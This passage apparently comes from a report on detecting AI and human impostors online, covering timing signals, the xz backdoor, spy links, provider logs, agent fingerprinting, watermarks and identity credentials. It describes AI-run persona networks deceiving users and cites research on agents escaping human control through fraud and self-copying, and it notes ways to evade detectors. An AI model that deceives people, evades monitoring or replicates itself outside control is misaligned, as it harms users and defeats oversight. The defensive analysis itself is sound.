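Timing can also suggest that a worker is not where they claim to be. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* describes an administrator whom Amazon hired through a staffing agency. The agency believed the administrator lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the usual few dozen. Amazon watched the administrator's work for a few days and concluded that a North Korean was operating the laptop from far away.

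The delay occurs because someone who controls a laptop remotely has to send each key press to it over the internet. A signal in an optical cable takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, so a connection of 10,000 kilometres adds at least 50 milliseconds in each direction. Workers can improve their English or programming with practice, but they can't reduce this minimum delay.

An honest worker might have the same delay because of a poor satellite connection or because their traffic passes through a distant office. Amazon had other reasons to take the alarm seriously. *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, said the company would not have found the worker if it had not already been looking for North Koreans. Schmidt is also the source for the delay, so the public account comes largely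 from Amazon.

A long keystroke delay can be a sign that a human contractor is lying about their location, but it is of limited use for detecting AI agents. An agent can run near the laptop it controls, so a normal delay is no evidence that a person is typing.

### Jia Tan's two years of useful work

Watching someone for longer doesn't always help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, describes an impostor called Jia Tan whom other programmers could observe for more than two years. Jia Tan worked hard and well on XZ, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The project eventually let Jia Tan change the code directly, and later made them one of the maintainers who run it.

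Jia Tan used that position to hide malicious code in a new release of XZ. On some versions of Linux, the code also affected OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, where it could receive secret commands. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* reports that a contributor to Fedora, a version of Linux, said Jia Tan had urged them to adopt the release for its "great new features". Jia Tan also tried to get it into Ubuntu, another version, days before a deadline for changes.

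In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund, who was not investigating Jia Tan, noticed that logins had become slower. By his measurements, the hidden code had increased the time a login attempt took to fail from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds (Openwall, 2024). Few versions of Linux had adopted the new release by then, and most of those were test versions.

Jia Tan started before AI agents could do such work, so the impostor was presumably one or more people. A behavioural consistency check would have found little wrong, because a keen volunteer would also write useful code, accept more responsibility and want others to adopt the new release. Two years of this work gave the project more reason to trust Jia Tan but almost no information about what Jia Tan planned to do with that trust. Similarly, Shmyrev's satisfied customers could confirm that he sold 3D printing, but not why he was in Brazil.

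A project can protect itself better by inspecting every important change, even those written by trusted maintainers. These inspections will matter more if AI agents start doing what Jia Tan did. That operation took years of skilled human work, while an operator with AI agents could build up several trusted contributors at once and spend much less while waiting.

GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account within hours of the XZ backdoor's discovery, but it also suspended the account of Lasse Collin, a real maintainer of the project. Collin then had to remove Jia Tan's changes.

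### Why these signals stop working

An agent can become harder to detect even if its maker isn't trying to hide it. Many of the signals come from details of its software, and a routine update can change them. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria kept the two open-source agents at fixed versions but could not do this with the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint changed during their experiments.

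Some signals should stay useful longer than others. The number of processor cores can change as soon as a company moves its agent to a different computer. Pauses between actions may remain useful for longer, because an agent has to read each new page before it can plan its next step. Nilforushan and colleagues found differences in this timing even when existing detectors detected nothing. But faster models will change these pauses too.

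Human behaviour also changes. A password manager can fill in a login form without any key presses, and some people now dictate messages they used to type. If a detector was trained on human behaviour from before these habits spread, its false-alarm rate will rise even if agents don't change.

A website therefore needs to retest its detector regularly on both current agents and real people, as an examiner retests private questions. The real people can be customers whose identities the website has confirmed by other means.

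### People who look like software

Some people will fail these checks no matter how often the website updates them. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, and may never use a mouse. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, which looks like pasting. Someone who controls a computer with their eyes may move the pointer in jumps, and a browser that protects privacy may hide or alter the traits in its fingerprint.

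The studies provide almost no evidence about these groups. The human participants in *FP-Agent* were all students, and the human sessions that Choudhary and colleagues used came from visual puzzles that a blind person could not have solved. Nilforushan and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm rate does not cover people who use assistive software.

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose a website has 10,000 visitors, including 50 agents and 100 people who use only the keyboard. If it flags everyone who never moves a mouse, it might catch all 50 agents and wrongly flag only those 100 people. Its false-alarm rate would be about 1% overall but 100% among keyboard-only users. These users would fail the check on every visit, so repeating it would not clear them.

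Suspicious habits away from the computer can also have innocent explanations. A woman hiding from a violent former husband may avoid cameras as carefully as Shmyrev did, and keep her address and past private, for her own safety.

A website can reduce the harm by giving flagged visitors a second check that does not depend on the same ability as the first. A flagged blind customer, for example, will fail again if the second check requires her to drag a puzzle piece across the screen.

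## Tracing the link to whoever runs the impostor

An impostor who passes every check on behaviour may still need to stay in touch with whoever sent them. A spy who never reports is useless to the service, and the messages, money and equipment that link the two are hard to explain if found. In October 2011, German police caught a Russian illegal while a message from Moscow was arriving.

### The Anschlags' radio

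The couple called themselves Andreas and Heidrun Anschlag and said they were Austrians who had grown up in South America. According to The Local's *Court jails Russian spy couple* (2013), the KGB planted them in West Germany from 1988, and they later worked for its foreign intelligence successor, the SVR. He was an engineer in the car industry and she was a housewife. Their daughter reportedly did not know they were spies. Their Austrian identity began in 1984, when a lawyer used forged papers to register Andreas as a resident of a village of about 500 people. The KGB paid the local official who approved the registration.

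From 2008 to 2011 the Anschlags passed on documents from an official in the Dutch foreign ministry. They left material in hiding places, such as under particular trees, for staff of the Russian consulate in Bonn to collect.

The couple received most of their instructions by shortwave radio. A transmitter in Russia sent the same series of tones on several frequencies, and the couple fed them from an ordinary receiver into a laptop. A program compared three copies to remove errors, then decoded the message. Anyone in Europe could pick up the signal, so it did not reveal the intended recipient.

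Replying was harder because the Anschlags' satellite transmitter, hidden in a laptop bag, worked only when a Russian satellite was within range. Sometimes the transmission failed, and they had to try again from under a skylight or among the fruit trees in the garden. In 2011 they also exchanged coded comments with Moscow under YouTube videos of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo.

Accounts differ on how Germany found them. The Local and DW's *Germany frees Russian spy* credit a tip from the United States, while other German reporting credits Austria. Both could be right, because the source who betrayed the American network of 2010 had also warned that Russia was using Latin American cover identities. German investigators then asked South American authorities about the couple's supposed births, and The Local reported that the passport details were false.

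The SVR realised that the Anschlags were in danger and told them to cut up their satellite transmitter, sink it in deep water and leave. Before they could leave, the police arrested Andreas at a flat he rented near his job and used his key to enter the family home in Michelbach, where Heidrun was upstairs writing down a shortwave message. In 2013 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison and her to five and a half. The court never learned their real names, and prosecutors could explain only the last three of their more than twenty years in Germany.

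The radio traffic was excellent evidence, but there is no sign that it provided the first lead. Listening to a broadcast leaves no trace, and a satellite transmitter is hard to notice if nobody is looking for it. The link became hard to hide only after the police had a house to search.

### What an AI impostor needs

An AI impostor uses its link far more often than the Anschlags used theirs. If it runs on a commercial model, its software must send the provider whatever the agent is reading and wait for a reply before every step. The provider can therefore keep a record of the whole operation, which no counterintelligence service had for an illegal.

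The agent needs other things too, and each of them can leave traces with a different company.

| What the impostor needs | Traces it may leave | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | Prompts, replies, login details | The model's provider |
| Computing power | Rental records, internet addresses | The cloud company; websites the agent visits |
| Payment | Card, bank or cryptocurrency records | Payment companies; anyone the operator pays |
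| Accounts | Phone numbers, sign-up times, shared devices | The website or social network |
| Instructions from an operator | Language, working hours, internal reports | The provider; the operator's staff |

Nobody in the last column sees everything. A provider may read a request for fifty angry comments without knowing where they will appear, while a social network sees the comments but not the request.

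Two companies can learn more by sharing what they know. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and attacked Western governments. Its analysts had AI-generated photographs and appeared in AI-generated videos. Meta found the network after OpenAI shared information with it, and traced it to people in Russia. They had spent about $6,400 on advertising and paid partly in Guatemalan quetzales, which didn't fit an Israeli institute with a mainly French audience. The operation reached hardly anyone, with about 200 followers on each of Facebook and Instagram.

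Operators can hide some of these links. For example, they can send their traffic through a proxy, a computer that relays it, so that websites receive the proxy's address instead of theirs. Meta found that an Iranian network aimed at several African countries used proxies and clean devices so that its accounts shared little equipment. This takes effort, and the operator has to get it right for every account.

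### Visitors that all updated at once

Routine maintenance can also reveal links between visitors that look unrelated. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new stream of automated visits to a large telecom carrier's websites, which began in September 2026, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks the stream grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors logged in, passed a second security step, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. All of them identified as ordinary desktop browsers.

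When a new version of the browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. The share of suspicious traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours, as one would expect if a single company updated all its machines.

A quick update is weak evidence about a single visitor. If customers switch at a steady rate over two weeks, about one in seven will have the new version after two days, compared with 98% of the agents, so the likelihood ratio is only about 7. The evidence is much stronger if a fraud team already suspects that ten accounts have the same owner and all ten switch within two days, because ten unconnected customers would do that only about once in 280 million tries.

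That calculation fails if the ten people work in one office, where the IT department updates every laptop on the same night. It also fails if the team chose those ten accounts because they had updated quickly.

The figures come from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots, and they don't show that anyone was doing harm. Its system rated more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic was allowed to continue under monitoring. Many of the visits probably came from agents that customers had asked to check their phone bills. An operator who wanted to hide could spread the next update over two weeks.

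### Accounts that support one another

In 2023 the operators of a Twitter botnet, a network of automated accounts, made the cruder mistake of letting some accounts post whatever ChatGPT produced, including its refusals. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched for posts containing "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Most of the accounts they found seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT, but the search also led to 1,140 fake accounts that promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites.

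An operator who knows about this mistake can prevent it with a simple filter. The accounts' relationships were more durable evidence. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from the university's Observatory on Social Media, reports that the best text detectors of the time could not separate these accounts from human ones, but their pattern of replies and reposts revealed them.

An operator can't easily remove that pattern, because mutual support is often the reason for having many accounts. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts that belonged to a commercial operation in Israel, which probably worked for several clients. Some of its main accounts posed as local news outlets or activists. Clusters of automated accounts made the main accounts look popular by posting comments that an AI company's service had tailored to each post. The operators called this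 method "Mother-Child". Even if the comments had been better, the same automated accounts would still have been commenting on the same main accounts.

This network is one of the clearest recent examples of AI impostors, since software both wrote and posted the comments. It spread messages about France's 2026 municipal elections, among other subjects, and used a small group of bots to target the mayoral campaign in New York.

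Many other campaigns described as AI operations rely on people to run the accounts. Meta also removed 35 accounts run from Iran by people posing as American students, activists and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed them on Instagram. The operators connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), they used AI for some of their memes and other posts and unsuccessfully asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate. An earlier Iranian network gave its characters detailed life stories and befriended American users before raising politics, as The Record's *Iran Instagram influence operation disrupted* (2026) describes. Meta's description of these cases does not establish that an AI agent held the conversations.

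*More sophistication, less slop*, a report by the security company Two Six Technologies, found little sign of a flood of new accounts. It estimates that Russia and China each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts on X throughout 2024 to 2026, and that these accounts halved their number of posts. The company thinks the operators were probably using AI to improve their content, not to create accounts.

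Meta says that every influence network in its August 2026 report used generative AI in some way, and that it found them all through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This is good evidence that AI has not made these methods useless, but it can't show how often the methods fail, since Meta could report only the networks it found.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

If investigators knew which model or product an agent was using, they would know which company to ask about it, but they can't rely on the name the agent gives. In one week of October 2026, Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace from software that falsely used the name of a popular AI agent while trying stolen passwords.

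An agent's actions are harder to fake than its name. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. They recorded the models' actions and their timing, trained a classifier on some of the sessions, and used it to identify the model behind each of the others.

The classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.45 for the hardest model to identify on one set of tasks to 0.96 out of 1 for the easiest on another. Guessing among 14 models would give about 0.07. Timing was the most useful clue, so the researchers added random delays between actions. The delays made the original classifier much less accurate, but one trained on delayed sessions recovered most of the accuracy.

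The method depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. When the researchers trained the classifier with one harness and tested it with another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An operator who writes a private harness could therefore defeat a classifier that was not trained on sessions from it.

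The classifier also had trouble with unfamiliar models. The researchers removed one model at a time from the training data, then tested whether the classifier could recognise it as new. It usually did better than chance, but not by much. With Seed-2.0-Lite, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks, although this was the model it identified most accurately when choosing from a known set of models.

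Agent products may be easier to identify than models, because each product has its own harness and network software. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five tasks that products were likely to handle differently. In one, a button appeared only when the visitor moved the pointer over a panel. An agent that reads the page's code might find the button without moving the pointer.

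The classifier distinguished six agent products, human visitors and traditional web crawlers without error when it used both network traffic and behaviour. Its F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests from a visitor. Claude and Gemini had nearly identical network traffic but used the mouse and keyboard differently. The researchers got the perfect result on a site they designed for the purpose, so the result on an ordinary shop's site would probably be lower.

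Identifying the product does not identify the operator. Millions of people may use the same model, just as thousands of harmless hobbyists own a shortwave receiver like Heidrun Anschlag's. The useful next step is to give the provider the exact time of a session and the pages the agent opened, so that it can look for a matching customer. The provider can do this only if it keeps suitable logs and has a legal basis for searching them.

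### What providers find in their own logs

Model providers sometimes investigate without being asked. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. Anthropic could also see instructions that were hidden from Facebook users, including that the personas should respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots.

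OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group wrote comments, as if from Americans, blaming data centres for high electricity prices. Its operators wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese, asked for results in English, and used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China. They also asked for code to log in to several social networks automatically.

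Language and a VPN are weak evidence on their own. A Chinese student in Ohio might write prompts in Chinese and ask for English text, and a dissident has good reason to use a VPN. OpenAI had better evidence in the work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to write or polish. The reports described plans for believable personas, backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from linking the accounts. OpenAI concluded that the group was probably the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

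The second group of accounts criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The group's vocabulary suggested links to China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed it.

These work reports are the closest equivalent to the spy's message home. Unlike a spy, an AI agent has no career, but the people who run it have managers who want to know what they are paying for. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that members of another Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their work, and that their accounts behaved much as the review described.

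The same habit of writing internal reports turned up in two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian group that wrote under the names of seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. It also used ChatGPT for internal reports. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) notes that the Russian group, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America, used ChatGPT to prepare reports for its superiors.

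The Russian centre also employed real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for. They would have passed an interview or a background check, because everything they said about themselves was true and the only deception was their employer's hidden link to Russia.

OpenAI's findings deserve some caution because outsiders can't inspect its logs and it has a commercial interest in the debate about data centres, which it accused the Chinese group of trying to influence. OpenAI found that the group's posts attracted little attention and exploited concerns people already had. A resident who complains about electricity prices, as the group did, is therefore no more likely to be an impostor.

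### The operator who tells

Defectors such as Aleksandr Poteyev exposed deep-cover spies whom nobody around them suspected. An operator or employee can also expose AI impostors, as happened with a secret experiment by University of Zurich researchers.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In some cases, a model first guessed a user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could appeal to them.

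The forum's moderators learned of the experiment afterwards from the researchers. In April 2025 the moderators told the users, many of whom were furious. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. They had written in a draft of the paper that no user raised concerns that AI might have produced the comments.

Reddit's own systems did somewhat better than its users. The company said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but what has been made public doesn't suggest that it had recognised them as a university experiment. Without the disclosure, the owner of the suspended accounts might have remained unknown.

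The researchers had a reason to come forward because they wanted to publish and couldn't do so without revealing what they had done. A fraudster has no such reason, but the fraudster's staff might. In 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk, who had taken a job at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, publicly described how its employees wrote posts under false identities.

The agency had hundreds of employees, any of whom could have talked. AI could make such disclosures rarer, because one person can now run a hundred personas without hiring writers. But many operators still buy services from others. Meta found that two Russian campaigns had used the same contractor, and that some scam groups specialise in creating accounts for other groups to use. Each supplier knows something about its customers and might be willing to report them.

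### Models with no provider and agents with no operator

An operator can avoid the provider's logs by running an open-weight model on private computers. Rilla and colleagues' cheapest survey agents already worked this way, so this doesn't require a government's budget. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that run locally. OpenAI could not explain why the two groups it caught had used ChatGPT instead. The groups in its reports may therefore be the less careful ones.

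Using a private model hides the prompts, but the impostor's accounts still need email addresses or phone numbers, its traffic still needs an internet address, and its personas may still support each other in a recognisable pattern. Meta can look for all of these without knowing which model wrote the comments. A single careful persona with its own device, address and phone number is much harder to find, because there are no other accounts to connect it to.

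An agent might also have no operator. In 2024 researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, considered whether agents outside human control could earn money through fraud, rent computers and copy themselves, and found no decisive barrier. Such an agent would have no manager to report to and no colleague who might defect. Sinan Can Demir learned the truth about "Lena Brandt" only because AISI's agent had an operator that investigated it.

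An agent with no operator would still need computing power. If it rents a machine, whoever it pays can close its account. If it breaks into one, the owner may notice a higher bill or a slower computer. Investigators could therefore stop one copy without learning where it came from, but they would have to find the others separately.

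## Asking for credentials and provenance

Companies and governments are trying to build an online equivalent of the password that American sentries used in the Ardennes. A website can ask for proof of what a visitor, an agent or a file is, instead of looking for signs of an impostor.

Credentials and provenance records can show whether a machine made some content, whether a human is behind an account, or whether that human is the one acting now. A valid answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A real woman can post software-generated pictures, and an agent can take over her account a minute after she verifies it.

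| Tool | Did a machine make this content? | Is there a human behind the account? | Is that human acting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record on a file | Often, if the record survives | No evidence | No evidence |
| Text watermark | Probably, if one company's model chose enough of the words | No evidence | No evidence |
| Text detector | An estimate based on style | No evidence | No evidence |
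| Personhood credential | No evidence | Yes, at least at sign-up | Only with a fresh check |
| Government digital wallet | No evidence | Yes, and often a named one | Only that someone unlocked the phone |
| Agent signature | No evidence | Not without a further credential | No; software is acting |

### Signed records on pictures and files

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file. When a camera takes a photograph, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and time, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add another signed record describing its changes. A viewer program recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and shows the file's history.

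AI companies use the same format to declare what their models have produced. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude attaches a record to supported image files, and that the record shows only that Claude made or processed the file. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was combining C2PA with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and had extended both to audio. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed ordinary photographs since 2025.

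A file's provenance record often disappears before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a picture is fake or genuine.

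A valid record can also be misleading. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken, and demonstrated it with an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates. The signature was genuine, as was Sergey Cherkasov's Brazilian passport, and in both cases the fault lay in what the issuer had accepted. An even simpler way to get a fake image signed is to display it on a good screen and photograph it.

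An AI impostor can avoid forgery by stealing a real person's holiday photograph. The photograph's provenance record would correctly show that a camera took it, but not whether the person in it runs the account.

### Watermarks in text

Copying and pasting a sentence leaves its signed record behind, so companies mark text through the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and several words will often do equally well. The model normally chooses among them using a random number, but a watermarking system makes the choice depend on a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can test whether the choices fit the key better than expected by chance.

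Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified version shows why the length of a text matters. Suppose the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. At every free choice, the model draws two suitable words and keeps the one with the higher score. The chosen word scores 0 only if both words did, so words score 1 at three-quarters of the free choices in watermarked text, compared with half in human text.

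If a detector flags any text in which at least 70% of the choices score 1, its error rates are:

| Free choices in the text | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 5.8% | 14 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.004% | About 23,000 |

Real systems are more elaborate, but they also need enough free choices, and Anthropic notes that factual statements and computer code offer fewer. United Nations University considers false alarms on human writing unlikely, because marked text is only a small part of everything a model could write. This is a good argument when the passage is long, but Anthropic's explanation gives no measured false-alarm rate.

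Many conversations with an AI impostor consist of short messages. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content does not require marks on text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Most messages in a romance scam would therefore be too short to need a mark.

By December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models as watermarked, although unusual settings could weaken the mark on six older ones. About 190 organisations had signed the EU code. OpenAI said in August that it would extend its marks to text as standards matured. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer controls its word selection and can leave the watermark out.

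Few people can check for the watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, but an ordinary dating site does not qualify. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

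Even a correct watermark detection shows only that a model chose some of the words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude to clean up a human draft could end up with a marked document. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a watermark on an immigrant's job application may mean only that she wrote it in another language and had Claude translate it.

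### Detectors without a key

Commercial text detectors such as GPTZero analyze only the wording, so they don't need the AI company's watermark key and can check text from any model, including one that doesn't watermark its output. Their error rates vary greatly.

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text in its tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a likelihood ratio of about 3. It withdrew the tool six months later because of low accuracy. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and many people write that way in a second language.

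Newer commercial detectors can be much more accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that the best commercial detector in their comparison made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of human texts. A school or employer therefore needs to know how often its particular detector wrongly flags human writing of the kind it will check.

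Text detectors are best suited to finding machine-written text, but many real people now use AI to write. An AI impostor can also copy a human's old messages, which no text detector should flag.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential works without establishing who wrote a message. In a 2024 proposal, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues required that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link a credential's uses on different websites.

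The largest project of this kind is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded it. A user visits an Orb, a metal device with cameras that check for a live human and photograph the irises. According to Dock's *Inside World ID*, the Orb turns the iris pattern into a code. World compares this code with those of earlier users to stop anyone from registering twice, and the new user's phone receives a credential.

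When a website later asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Worldcoin's documentation, *World ID*, explains that users can also prove they are doing something only once. The phone combines its secret with a label for the website's task to produce a number. That number is always the same for that person and task, so the website can refuse a second vote. The person's number is different everywhere else.

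Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that about 17.9 million people had signed up, by the company's count. Tinder was expanding a pilot program from Japan to the United States to let users verify that a real person was behind a profile. In October, EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) described two weaker options for people who had not visited an Orb. One is a quick phone check, and the other confirms details such as age from government documents.

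Only 17.9 million people, about 0.2% of humanity, have a World ID, so lacking one is no reason to suspect anyone. A website that treated it as suspicious would flag nearly every real person.

The credential is also weak evidence of who is using it today. TACEO's *MPC for iris code uniqueness* notes that World normally scans a person's iris only at sign-up. World introduced a face check to deter people from using a stolen or purchased phone. The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots Face Auth account verification to prevent fraud* explains that the user must match an earlier image before using the ID. Passing the check is evidence that the right person is present at that moment, but a front person can pass it and then hand the session to an agent.

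### Government wallets

A government digital wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials. The issuing authority first checks the applicant against its records, then puts signed identity data on the phone. When a website asks for a fact, such as whether the user is over 18, the user approves the request and the wallet sends that fact with proof that the authority vouched for it. A bank might ask for a full name, while a forum may need only an age.

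EU law requires every member state to offer at least one such wallet by the end of 2026, and many Europeans are only now getting access. In the United States, more than a dozen states issue driving licences that people can carry on their phones. Most online services still don't require either.

A wallet can prevent someone from altering an official record, but it can't correct a false one. If Brazil had put Cherkasov's false identity, Victor Muller Ferreira, in a wallet, every website that checked it would have received a valid signature. Wallets should work better against an AI agent acting alone, which would first have to get through a government's enrolment process. They offer less protection if a real citizen sets up the phone and gives the agent access.

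### What a verified account costs

Some people have already sold their personhood credentials. CryptoNewz (2023) reported in May that Worldcoin had admitted some people received incentives to sign up for IDs that went to somebody else's app. Each ID belonged to a real, unique human, but another person controlled it.

Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described iris scans from Cambodia being offered for less than $30, although it was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reported allegations of similar sales in Kenya. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reported that in 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT argued that a black market in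 verified accounts had weakened the project's original purpose.

These reports show that people have tried to trade the IDs and that some transfers succeeded, but not how common the trade is. The company can count only the sales it notices, and its figure is from when it had far fewer users.

Ordinary accounts are much cheaper. In December 2025, University of Cambridge researchers published prices from services that sell phone verification for fake accounts. The average was about $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At the American price, verifying 1,000 accounts would cost $260. If each account needed a different human's credential at $30, they would cost $30,000.

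So even a leaky credential could make large networks of fake accounts much less profitable. But it would do little to stop a single valuable impostor, because $30 is trivial compared with a payoff like the $25 million that fraudsters stole from Arup.

### Objections to iris scans and wallets

An iris is a permanent identifier, so someone whose iris data leaks can't choose a new one. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects to a for-profit company backed by venture capital spreading this technology. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, warns that an authoritarian government could use such a system to track people across borders, and that states might covertly acquire World IDs. Those IDs would be useful to the kind of intelligence service that once bought birth certificates.

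World replies that its design prevents tracking. Worldcoin's *Privacy* says that nobody, including the project's own contributors, can link a user's activity across apps or learn the person's iris code. The system protects the codes with multi-party computation, in which several computers compare data without any one of them holding all of it. This addresses the worry about websites tracking users better than the worry about sign-up, when people still have to trust the Orb and the company that makes it.

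Payment also makes consent doubtful. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, at least 400,000 São Paulo residents gave iris data between November 2024 and February 2025. Some told the reporter that their real interest was cryptocurrency. Brazil's data protection authority banned payments for the scans in January 2025, arguing that payment could interfere with free consent.

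European wallets raise a different privacy problem. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that if a wallet presents the same signature repeatedly, websites can compare records and recognise its owner. The wallets' designers proposed issuing batches of single-use signatures. Websites can't match these, but the authority that issued them could still help identify the person.

World says it can include people whom governments leave out, because an Orb does not require a passport or birth certificate. This helps a stateless person who lives near an Orb, but someone who lives far from one, or has an eye condition that prevents a scan, needs another route. Government wallets exclude people without the right papers or a suitable phone. EU law addresses this by making the wallet voluntary and forbidding services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. A website that follows this rule has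 to offer another way to get in, which impostors can also try.

### Agents that sign their requests

Honest agents can identify themselves with Web Bot Auth, the signature method behind schemes such as Cloudflare's Signed Agents. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, which it publishes. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. This would expose software that falsely claims to be a well-known agent, such as that used by the password thieves Cequence counted on a marketplace.

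Signing is voluntary. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves, and that some harmless agents don't sign either. An unsigned visitor could therefore be a person, an honest agent or an impostor.

A valid signature also doesn't prevent an operator from changing an agent's model or instructions after registering it, so *AI Identity* (2026) argues that checking an agent once is inherently incomplete. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that one operator can run many agents that look independent. A limit of one credential per human relies on people being unable to copy themselves, so it doesn't carry over to agents, which an operator can copy with almost no effort.

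World's approach is to connect each agent to a verified person. In *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, Snow (2026) reported in March that a new toolkit would let people delegate their World ID to an agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes how the user connects a proof of personhood, creates an access key and links it to a supported agent. A shop could then limit each person to two concert tickets, however many agents they use.

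The credential in this arrangement shows that a human is behind the account but may not be the one acting now. That is enough for buying tickets, but it doesn't help someone on a dating site who wants to know who is writing. The system also can't easily tell a woman whose agent renews her insurance from a front person who has rented out her ID, since both have authorised an agent. Okta and Vercel are working with World on a narrower check that a real human approved a particular action, such as a payment.

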